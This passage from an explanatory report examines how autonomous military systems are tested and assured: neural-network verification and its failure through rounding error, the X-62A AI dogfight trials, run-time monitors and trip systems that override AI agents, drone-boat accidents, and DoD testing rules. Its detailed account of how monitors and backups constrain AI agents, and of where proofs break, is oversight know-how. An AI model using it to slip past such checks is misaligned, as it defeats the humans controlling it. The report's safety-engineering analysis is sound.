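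To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. When they could not prove that the rounded system was safe, they made the grid finer, until they found encounters in which the original networks also failed. The networks failed even though Bak and Tran had made the problem easy by assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that obeyed the advice at once and an intruder that flew straight. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. The system could still fail to prevent a collision, even though Property 3 had held in every network that Katz and colleagues checked. The finding applies to an early prototype, not to the lookup table.

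Every proof of this kind depends on the assumption of perfect sensors, because it covers only the numbers that reach the network. If the radar reports an intruder at 40,000 feet when it is really at 1,600, the network may advise "clear of conflict", which is correct for 40,000 feet, and the aircraft could collide even though the proof holds.

Computer arithmetic causes a subtler problem, related to the rounding in the Patriot's clock. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which comes to 0 in the usual 64-bit format because the computer cannot store $2^{53} + 1$ and rounds it down to $2^{53}$. If the computer subtracts $2^{53}$ from itself before adding 1, it gets 1. A network that runs on one chip during verification and on another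 in an aircraft may add its numbers in a different order and so produce a different result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can make a supposed proof false. Their systematic search found inputs on which a network broke a property that a verifier had reported as proved. Katz and colleagues had Reluplex measure its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restore its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Rounding matters only when two scores are almost equal, so one precaution is to prove that the forbidden advice loses by a margin larger than any likely rounding error.

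Verification programs can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted at least one incorrect or unsupported verdict against eight of the 13 programs. One program had 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The winner had one, on a set of checks designed to catch faulty verifiers. Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed, since the organisers often do not know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another program produces a valid counterexample. On 200 checks of image classifiers, for instance, one program reported proving every property, while the next best reported proving 123. Nobody refuted these results, but the program had given wrong verdicts elsewhere. In the longer term, the organisers want each program to supply a written proof that others could check.

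### No formula for "combatant"

The region in property 3 is defined by five ranges of numbers, each in feet, radians or feet per second. A commander might want a similar proof that a weapon never attacks a person who is surrendering, but the input would then be a picture, and nobody can define a surrendering person or a tank in terms of pixel brightness.

"Combatant" is harder still, because the picture may not contain the answer. A soldier and a farmer guarding his goats may carry the same rifle, but they differ in what they belong to and what they are doing.

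Researchers usually prove something narrower, that the network's label for a picture whose right answer they know stays the same when the brightness of each pixel changes by a small amount. For one classifier in the competition, which labels small colour photographs, the allowed change was less than 1 per cent of the brightness scale. The classifier correctly labelled 84 per cent of its test pictures, and a verifier could prove that the label stayed correct under such changes for 66 per cent. This gives some protection against noise and some kinds of deliberate tampering. It does not cover a tractor photographed from a new direction, because nearly every pixel then changes by more than 1 per cent.

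A more ambitious method uses a second network to generate images, such as the view from a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers connect this network to the one under test and verify the two together, with only those four inputs. Several programs in the competition completed all 60 checks of one such pair. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so engineers still have to compare those images with the real world, as they do with a simulator.

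Formal proofs therefore suit the parts of a weapon that deal with quantities, such as navigation, fuel and fuse timing. Engineers could in principle prove that a munition never leaves a given area, but proving that it never attacks a civilian would require a formal definition of a civilian, which nobody has.

### The X-62A: from simulator to dogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, runs the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. Its developers trained AI agents to fly an F-16 in simulated dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents went from simulation to a real aircraft in less than three years. In early December 2022, developers loaded them into the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California and flew it several times over a few days.

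DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between that month and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team increased the danger gradually. The agents first flew defensive manoeuvres and later attacked a crewed F-16 nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, just over a second from meeting if that was their closing speed.

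Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, so the published results are evidence about safety rather than skill.

The flights are limited evidence even about safety. Twenty-one flights without an intervention would exclude only intervention rates above 13 per cent per flight, and not every flight was a dogfight. The agents also kept changing, so strictly each new version started with no record of its own. Engineers retrained them daily, reprogrammed the aircraft overnight and flew it the next morning. In all, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight.

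That rate of change would be reckless on an ordinary aircraft. The X-62A's crews could accept it because the pilots and a trip system (which disconnects something when it exceeds a limit) stayed in place while the agents changed, so the crews were not relying on the agents to be safe. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft's "safety trip system" let a team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness or safety issues.

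### Monitor, switching rule and backup

Run-time assurance automates part of what the safety pilots did. Suppose an agent may fly a jet as it likes but must stay at least 500 metres above the ground. A monitor reads the jet's height and rate of descent many times a second. A switching rule decides when a trusted backup takes over, levels the wings and pulls up. The backup can be a very simple program.

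The rule cannot wait until the jet reaches 500 metres, because by then the limit is already lost. Let $v$ be the rate of descent, $a$ the upward acceleration that the backup can achieve, and $t$ the delay before it takes effect. The jet goes on losing height during the delay and during the pull-up, so the backup has to take over as soon as the height above the limit falls to

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

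At 100 metres per second, with half a second's delay and an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the margin is $50 + 250 = 300$ metres. The agent may dive to 800 metres, where the backup takes over and levels the jet off at 500. At 200 metres per second the margin is 1,100 metres, so the backup has to take over at 1,600. Once the jet is climbing with plenty of room, the monitor can return control to the agent.

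The monitor applies the same rule whether the agent is diving because of a coding error, an unfamiliar cloud or a clever attack that the agent misjudged. Run-time assurance therefore works with agents that nobody can verify. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the rule and the backup, which deal with a few measured quantities and may be short enough to prove correct.

A sudden pull-up is a crude way to enforce a limit, and it would spoil many legitimate manoeuvres. A gentler method lets the agent keep control and changes its commands only as much as necessary. In the simplest version, the jet may never descend faster than a fixed fraction, perhaps a fifth, of its remaining height above the limit per second. At 500 metres above the limit it may descend at 100 metres per second, and at 50 metres at only 10. The allowed rate falls to zero at the limit, so the jet never crosses it. Engineers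 call the quantity that must stay positive (here, the height above the limit) a control barrier function.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes combining the two methods to keep an aircraft away from other traffic and inside a permitted area. The researchers tested this on a simulated X-62A. A neural network flew the X-62A straight and level towards another aircraft, and the run-time assurance had to steer the X-62A away.

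Real flights followed in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports 14 successful tests, out of 14, of a system called Guardrails on the X-62A, with various combinations of limits. A human pilot flew the aircraft and in some tests deliberately tried to break the limits. Fourteen tests are few, but the mathematics already covers every command the pilot could give, provided that the real aircraft behaves as the equations predict. The flights mainly tested whether it does. A pilot trying to break a limit is probably a severe test, though a trained agent might find combinations of commands that a person would not think of.

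Several limits are harder to enforce together than one alone because they can conflict. If the jet is just above its lowest permitted height and another aircraft is just above the jet, pulling up to stay above the minimum height would bring the jet too close to the other aircraft. The monitor then has to act earlier, before the jet reaches a position from which no safe manoeuvre exists.

The method also depends on accurate sensors. If the altimeter reads 300 metres too high, even a monitor that works perfectly will let the aircraft fly 300 metres below the intended floor. But an altimeter is easier to check than a target recogniser, and an aircraft can carry several that work on different principles.

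DARPA has since moved on to ordinary F-16s. In July 2026 an agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to DARPA (2026). A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these aircraft to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range.

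*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In the 2023 dogfights, everyone knew the other F-16 was the opponent. But beyond visual range, a possible opponent is a track on a display, as the Tornado was for the Patriot crew.

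### Limits for weapons

The X-62A trials tested limits on flight, but the same structure could restrict attacks. Suppose a monitor allows the munition that hunts for missile launchers to attack only inside an area ten kilometres square, only during the first 30 minutes, and only if the target is a launcher. If the munition is about to break one of these rules, the backup disarms the warhead and lands the munition in an empty field.

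The rules on place and time work much like a minimum altitude. Satellite navigation provides the position and a clock provides the time, and neither depends on the network that recognises targets. An enemy can jam satellite navigation, but the monitor can disarm the munition if the signal is lost. However badly the recogniser performs, the munition will not attack a town 20 kilometres away or a convoy that arrives the next morning.

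These rules also give the munition fewer chances to make a mistake. If it passes 40 harmless vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks one in 1,000, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 2 per cent in 30 minutes and 27 per cent in eight hours. The error rate per vehicle doesn't change, so someone who drives a tractor through the box during those 30 minutes is as likely to be attacked as before.

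The third rule cannot protect the tractor driver from a misidentification, because the monitor has no instrument that measures whether something is a launcher and relies on the recogniser's label. If the recogniser labels the tractor a launcher, the monitor finds that label on the permitted list and allows the attack. The rule does catch some other faults, such as a planning error that sends the munition towards a vehicle correctly labelled as a tractor.

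A monitor that could detect the mistake would need its own reliable way of telling launchers from tractors. If engineers had one, they would put it in the recogniser. A physical measurement can sometimes catch some of the mistakes. A rule that the target must be at least ten metres long would spare most tractors, though not a lorry and trailer. A rule that the target must be transmitting on a military radar frequency would spare nearly all civilian vehicles, but not a friendly radar, and it would also exclude launchers that were not transmitting.

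Limits on where a weapon may fire can help in a similar way when commanders know where friendly forces will be. A rule against firing into the route that aircraft used to return to Ali Al Salem might have saved the Tornado, even though the Patriot's computer would still have classified the aircraft as a missile. The rule would also have left a gap in the defences against real missiles coming from that direction.

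Weapons also differ from aircraft in how safe their backup action is. The jet's backup is safe in nearly every situation, because a jet with enough room can climb. A weapon's obvious backup is to hold fire. That is safe for a munition looking for launchers, since the worst result is a missed target. But for a battery that protects a barracks from ballistic missiles, holding fire can be deadly, as it was at Dhahran, and then neither firing nor holding fire is safe enough to be the default.

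## Drone boats and attack drones in trials, 2025 and 2026

Unlike an aircraft, a drone boat in trouble can stop, but stopping was not always safe in the US Navy's 2025 trials. In May, boats that had stopped by themselves became a hazard to other vessels, and in July a drone boat ran over another that had stalled. Between those two events, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towboat. None of the boats fired a weapon, and no published account attributes the incidents to hacking or jamming.

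The Navy was under time pressure because Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of sea and air drones by August 2025. Several companies were supplying boats and the software to control them.

### Three failures at sea

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, control software made by the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the part of a Wall Street Journal article that gives these details. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the same article but puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen, so perhaps not all 30 stopped.

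In a routine follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril had misguided the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that a software fault had stopped the boats and was fixed before testing resumed. The company added that large joint events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear.

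Both the sailors and the maker pointed to the software, but neither explained what the inputs were or why the boats rejected them. The cause could have been a coding error, a wrong setting, or a message that one company's product sent in a format another company's product did not accept.

The June accident is better documented. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), another blog post, quotes an account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. On 23 June, towboats were pulling drone boats out of a harbour near the naval base at Port Hueneme, California. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. One of them, a BlackSea Technologies boat running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, switched into autonomy mode. It sped off on its towline, swerving from side to side, and the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain could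 not take control of the drone. While he was in the water, the drone turned and came towards the towboat at speed, until another captain put his boat in the way. A third towboat picked the man up. The accident lasted about three minutes.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee. The Navy command in charge told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

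A person probably started the accident, but the machine's rules made it worse. In autonomy mode, the drone boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. If the towline was shorter than that, as seems likely, the drone boat broke this rule as soon as the mode came on and could not move far enough away to comply, which would be a specification error. The rule does not explain why the drone boat later drove towards the towboat, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear. Testers could have looked for this hazard beforehand by switching on autonomy with the drone boat tied to an empty boat.

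The July collision involved boats from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and that the other hit it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat came in fast, hit a wave, rode over the other's foredeck and apparently carried on. Judging by their appearance, the stalled boat was Saronic's and the moving one was BlackSea's.

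A software glitch may explain why the first boat stopped, but not why the second failed to avoid it. BlackSea's boat can steer itself or take remote commands, and the reports do not say which it was doing. It might have failed to detect the stalled boat, detected it but set a bad course, or followed an operator's command. One anonymous source told Reuters that both the June and July accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

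### Attack drones and the missing counts

An attack drone that guides itself can also fail by choosing the wrong target. Published figures seldom separate this error from other failures. For example, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones, winged aircraft that can carry a camera or a warhead, crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after diving 8,000 feet. The report gives no cause, and the first test concerned flight and surveillance, so the crashes are not evidence about target recognition.

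Anduril did describe one software fault in an Altius trial. The fault made the launch tube recoil in a way that looked unsafe. Routine checks at a separate site revealed it, engineers corrected it, and the drone flew two days later. The testing worked, but again the fault had nothing to do with targets.

The combat record is just as hard to interpret. Anduril's founder said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Britain's defence ministry reported that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Neither gave the number of launches, misses or wrong targets. Anduril also reported more than 2,000 flight hours but not its test results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Ukraine's armed forces treat weapons' effectiveness as secret.

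Anduril gives one hit rate. It said that early in the war in Ukraine, electronic warfare left many drones hitting their targets only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, so the figure mostly measures jamming. Jamming also caused problems there for Anduril's Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter. A later model of the Ghost spun out of control in Germany in January 2025, which the company blamed on a rotor problem.

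A useful record would separate the causes. Suppose an army launches 40 attack drones.

| Outcome | Drones |
|---|---|
| Mechanical failure on the way | 4 |
| Lost to jamming | 10 |
| Hit the intended target | 20 |
| Attacked the intended target but missed | 4 |
| Attacked something else | 2 |

The maker could truthfully report that 50 per cent of the drones launched hit their targets, or 77 per cent of those that attacked. Neither figure shows that two of the 26 attacks, or 8 per cent, were on the wrong object. If the enemy jammed 30 drones instead of 10, only six would attack and the hit rate would fall to about 12 per cent, even though the recogniser would be no worse. Better protection against jamming would raise both the hit rate and the number of wrong attacks.

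### How an update makes old results out of date

Armed forces increasingly want to change a weapon's software while they are using it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a naval exercise in which deployable data centres on board processed images of more than 20 classes of ship, which shortens the time needed to train AI targeting models. A navy that can do this could send its drones a new targeting model during a campaign.

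For testing purposes, a retrained recogniser is a new system. When a programmer changes one rule in ordinary code, a reviewer can often work out which other parts depend on it. But retraining can slightly change every weight in a network, and nobody can tell from reading the new weights which answers will change. Suppose a drone's recogniser does badly in snow, so engineers retrain it with more snowy pictures, then test the old and new versions on the same 1,000 pictures.

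| Test pictures | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 800 summer scenes | 780 | 764 |
| 200 snowy scenes | 120 | 176 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 940 |

The overall score rises from 90 to 94 per cent, and the snow problem is much smaller. But mistakes in summer rise from 20 to 36, so in a summer campaign the new version would be wrong nearly twice as often. Some of those mistakes would be on vehicles that the old version recognised, so soldiers who had learned where the old version failed would not expect them.

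The numbers are invented, but Shaya's radar networks also became worse at recognising some vehicles from a steep angle when he added steep-angle pictures of other vehicles.

Frequent updates also leave little time to test any one version. At ten trials a day, it would take ten months to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A maker that updated its recogniser every week would release some 43 versions in that time, each with no more than 70 trials of its own.

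### Ways to catch what an update breaks

Schmidt and Guertin (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can evaluate it. Both directed the Pentagon's office for independent operational testing, which has since lost many of its staff, so they have a stake in the subject as well as experience. They want automated regression tests run after every software change.

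For a trained model, the regression suite is a fixed set of labelled pictures or recorded encounters, including every known past failure. A sensible rule would reject a new version if its score fell noticeably in any important condition, even if its overall score improved. That rule would have stopped the snow update, or at least restricted it to winter.

The suite contains only conditions that somebody thought to include. It also becomes less informative with use, because developers keep the versions that do well on it. Suppose they train 20 versions that all recognise 85 per cent of vehicles in snow, and test each on 100 snowy pictures. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 91 per cent on average, by chance alone. Testers can reduce this problem by withholding some pictures from developers and replacing them regularly.

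One company's test suite also does not test its connections to other companies' products. If five products must work together and each has three versions in service, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations of versions. Schmidt and Guertin give the example of Project Overmatch, the Navy's effort to connect its forces. The Navy delivered a capability quickly by over-the-air update, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale was complex and slow.

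Staged release limits the damage from faults that the test suite misses. The navy first gives the update to a few boats, watches them, and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Schmidt and Guertin recommend fielding updates in a controlled "beta" form where possible, so that crews can quickly return to the old version.

The longer the first stage of an update lasts, the more likely it is to reveal a fault. Suppose 100 boats each run for ten hours a day, and an update makes a boat lurch once in every 200 hours on average. If the navy updates five boats first, they run for a combined 50 hours in a day, which gives a 22 per cent chance of seeing the fault. In two weeks they run for 700 hours, and the chance rises to 97 per cent. If the navy updated all 100 boats after one day without a lurch, it could expect five lurches a day.

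Even two weeks would not reveal a fault that occurs only in winter or only when 50 boats manoeuvre together. During the release, old and new versions also have to work together, a combination that may never have been tested. Going back to the old version restores any fault the update was meant to correct, and it cannot undo an attack a drone has already made.

Some makers test in stages before fielding. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports that two boats from the American shipbuilder HII went through company demonstrations, government assessments of their autonomy, and tests in degraded conditions. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that Anduril and the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai later demonstrated a larger vessel using Lattice. That demonstration included responses to system failures, which is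 relevant after the stalled boats of 2025, but it lasted about three and a half hours. Both accounts rely on company statements and give no failure counts.

If a drone stores its sensor data, engineers can replay old missions through updated recognition software and compare the results. Replay is less reliable for testing steering and tactics, because if the new version would have turned left where the old one went straight, the rest of the recording doesn't match what the drone's sensors would have received.

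Many of the most important recordings are also hard to obtain. An attack drone destroys itself when it hits, so its data survive only if it transmitted them beforehand, and jamming may prevent that. Someone must then work out what the drone actually hit. gCaptain's *Sea drone warfare has arrived and the U.S. is floundering* cites two Navy sources who said the Navy had too few sailors trained to analyse the data sent back by the surveillance drones it used earlier.

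Incident reports can spread a lesson from one crew or company to the rest. After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down. The boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their mode. Rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. Otherwise, an operator might have made the same mistake with another company's boat.

But somebody has to notice an error before it can be reported, and a drone that destroys the wrong lorry far behind enemy lines may be recorded as a success. In the public AI Incident Database, *Incident 1561* describes the capsized towboat in terms taken from earlier reporting. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes both the June and July accidents to AI-related malfunctions, although investigators traced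 the first to an operator's command. A count of such entries would therefore partly reflect how accidents were labelled, not just how often AI failed. The databases also cannot show a failure rate, because few makers publish how many trials went well.

### How fast to field

Anduril defends its record by saying "we do fail … a lot". It says more than 200 engineers at six sites conduct thousands of tests a year, and that the failures reported in the press are a tiny fraction of those tests. Much of this defence is reasonable. A developer that never fails in trials is probably choosing easy ones, and the boats that sat idle in May revealed a problem that testing each product separately might never have found. The early Ghost's poor performance in Ukraine led to a substantial redesign.

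Delay also has drawbacks, since a navy without drone boats may have to send sailors instead. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in April, a senator complained of the Navy's "lagging approach" and said that it had wanted to keep studying medium-sized unmanned vessels until 2029 before considering a real programme.

Anduril also cites the view that an "85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. Whether that is true depends on how the other 15 per cent fail. A commander can launch more drones to replace those that crash in the sea or miss, but if the failures are attacks on fishing boats, launching more will kill more fishermen.

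The argument for failing early also depends on the failures happening before the weapons enter service. By August 2025 BlackSea had delivered more than 100 of its boats and was in full production, so the Navy learned some of that summer's lessons after it had the boats. On the day of the Air Force's Altius demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of the drones, worth up to $50 million. Schmidt and Guertin describe a similar delay with the F-35: a trustworthy combat simulator became available only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft, which made the faults it revealed more expensive to fix. They warn that a culture of "field it fast and fix it later" greatly increases the risk to operations and safety.

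Armed forces can move quickly with some uses of a drone and slowly with others. An unarmed boat that surveys a harbour can receive weekly software updates if a crewed boat stays nearby and can shut it down, which the towboat captain in June could not do. Replicator's managers apparently drew a similar line. According to the account that Isegoria quotes, they were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. The choice will come up again with bigger vessels. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Navy announced contracts for 30 medium unmanned surface vessels at around $40 million each. If the Navy wants to use six months of unarmed patrols to justify arming such a vessel, it will have to keep the software unchanged throughout, or work out how much of the patrol record still applies to the software version on the armed vessel.

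## The United States' rules for testing autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not cover an unarmed drone boat, but it would if the Navy gave the boat a gun and let it choose its own targets. The directive requires realistic tests before anyone fields such a weapon, more tests when the weapon changes, and in many cases the approval of senior officials. A 2024 manual explains how to run some of the tests, and two 2025 guidebooks give advice on others.

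The department wrote these rules itself and can change them without asking Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. Five days later, a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law.

### Which version is in force

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still presented its requirements as current policy. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) until 3 September to issue an update.

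No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, though the department could have revised it without publishing the new text.

### What the directive requires of tests

The directive applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Both must go through verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing, whichever process the department uses to buy them. Developmental testing looks for faults and checks technical requirements while engineers are still building the weapon. Ordinary quality assurance covers little of what testers have to do, which includes finding out whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and looking for behaviour that nobody planned.

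The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A run-time monitor could enforce these limits.

The directive's stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. "Minimise" here means reducing such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some balance is unavoidable, because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target. The directive does not specify an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. The threshold chosen largely determines how many trials a weapon needs.

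After the first operational test, any change to the weapon requires more testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers also have to identify new "operating states", such as a mode in which the weapon circles while it waits for permission. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

These rules suit conventional software better than trained recognisers. The snow update in the previous section nearly doubled the drone's mistakes in summer, but it would not have affected an abort button or a limit on the search area. The directive separately requires monitoring for changes that might cause unintended engagements, which should cover this case if somebody notices the summer mistakes. Retesting also depends partly on instructions from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the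 Pentagon's independent test office, so the size of that office's staff matters.

Tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's AI with new data. This ability makes errors easier to correct, though the corrections need testing too.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons designed to attack need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and the distinction depends on how specifically the operator chooses targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects a particular column of three launchers, but autonomous if he tells it to attack any launcher of a certain model, because a type of target is not a "specific target group".

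Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are also exempt. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones are exempt if they target equipment rather than people. For bases and crewed vehicles and ships, the attack must also be too fast or too large for people to handle by ordinary means.

The Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify in their automatic modes, so the exemption covers the kinds of weapon with the best-documented friendly-fire accidents. The speed of the attacks is the obvious justification, but it also leaves operators less time to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, which they must be able to do under the directive's definition of a supervised weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act, and their first mistake killed two people.

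Weapons exempt from senior review must still undergo all the required testing. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but this power does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. However, a waiver removes the review at which senior officials must confirm that the tests took place.

### What the manual adds

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whether or not they carry weapons. Its most useful addition to ordinary software testing is its rules about data.

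| Data set | Who uses it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Adjusting the model's weights |
| Validation | Developers | Checking progress and tuning the training |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring the finished model |
| Independent test | Testers only | Estimating how the model will perform in operation |

The shared test set may come from the same source as the training pictures, so a network that relies on the background could still do well on it. The independent set has to represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, and testers must withhold it from the developers. Testers also get access to the training data, so they can look for gaps such as the missing overhead views in the Air Force's experiment.

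The manual requires the independent set to have no "common instance" with the other sets. Neighbouring frames from one drone video count as different instances, so the independent set can meet this rule and still contain near-duplicates of pictures in the other sets. The manual also requires a definition of what makes a test adequate, and suggests measuring how different the test pictures are from the training pictures, which should expose the near-duplicates.

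Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce two different networks. Conventional code rebuilt from the same source normally behaves the same way, so old test results still apply. A maker that retrains its recogniser from scratch can't assume that they do, even if the training pictures are the same.

The manual also lists methods that ordinary projects might not use. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. In differential testing, testers compare the outputs of similar programs and investigate any disagreement. Differential testing is useful for trained models because testers don't need to know the right answer in advance, although it misses any error that the programs share.

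Operational testers must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. The Army had relied on the Patriot's operators to do this without testing whether they could. Once a system is in service, test organisations must help monitor it, help detect when its inputs start to differ from earlier data, and support ways of returning it to an earlier version.

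Much of the manual is binding on the department. Programme managers "must" provide data, and testers "must" withhold some of it. Testing "may include" evaluating the AI model on its own before engineers install it in the weapon. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programmes he oversees. The manual sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials.

The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The directive still covers weapons that use these methods, but testers have only its general requirements to follow. This gap could become more important because the White House wants the most advanced commercial models available to national security staff "without delay".

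### What the guidebooks advise

The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises involving testers from the start and using mathematical proofs where possible, but it is not binding. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, is not binding either, and states that it "is not a directive". It covers whole machines that act in the physical world and is mainly for government teams that test them during development.

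One difficulty the guidebook lists is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. For the imaginary harbour gun, "fire on hostile boats" would have been too broad to test, while the rule about speed and radio replies was easy to test but wrong. The guidebook also notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the people who design, build and test the machine.

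Many of the methods it recommends could find or contain errors that ordinary tests miss. They include formal verification, run-time assurance, automated searches for the boundary between success and failure, and cognitive instrumentation, which records a machine's internal steps so that testers can see where a decision went wrong. Another is the assurance case, a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "the munition cannot leave its assigned area", to the evidence for it.

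A programme manager who is short of time could skip the proof or the search and still comply with the manual. Requiring managers to explain which methods they rejected and why would be a better remedy than making every method compulsory, because a team forced to prove something about every weapon might prove something trivial.

### One munition from design to service

Suppose the US Army wants to develop the loitering munition from the earlier examples, which hunts for missile launchers. Its operator will choose only an area and a type of launcher, so the weapon is autonomous. It is also offensive, so no exemption applies. The table combines the requirements of the directive and the manual.

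| Stage | Who tests or prepares the evidence | Who decides or oversees | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Army programme office | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Design, targeting logic, test plans, preliminary legal review |
| Development | The maker and the Army's developmental testers | Under secretary for research and engineering | Training data, model scores, early trials |
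| Operational test | The Army's operational test agency, with soldiers as users | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, if the programme is under his oversight | Withheld pictures, simulations, live trials, soldiers' performance |
| Before fielding | Army | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman | Test results, training, monitoring plan, full legal review |
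| In service | Army | Army, or the senior officials again if the weapon changes substantially | Field data and tests of updates |

The first approval comes before the weapon is finished. Officials check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the Army has a plan for testing the weapon.

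During the operational test, the Army's testers try the recogniser on pictures they withheld from its maker. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. The manual requires measures such as accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), recall (the share of launchers found) and precision (the share of vehicles labelled "launcher" that are launchers). The same error rates are assumed to apply in a war where launchers are rare.

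| | Withheld pictures | War |
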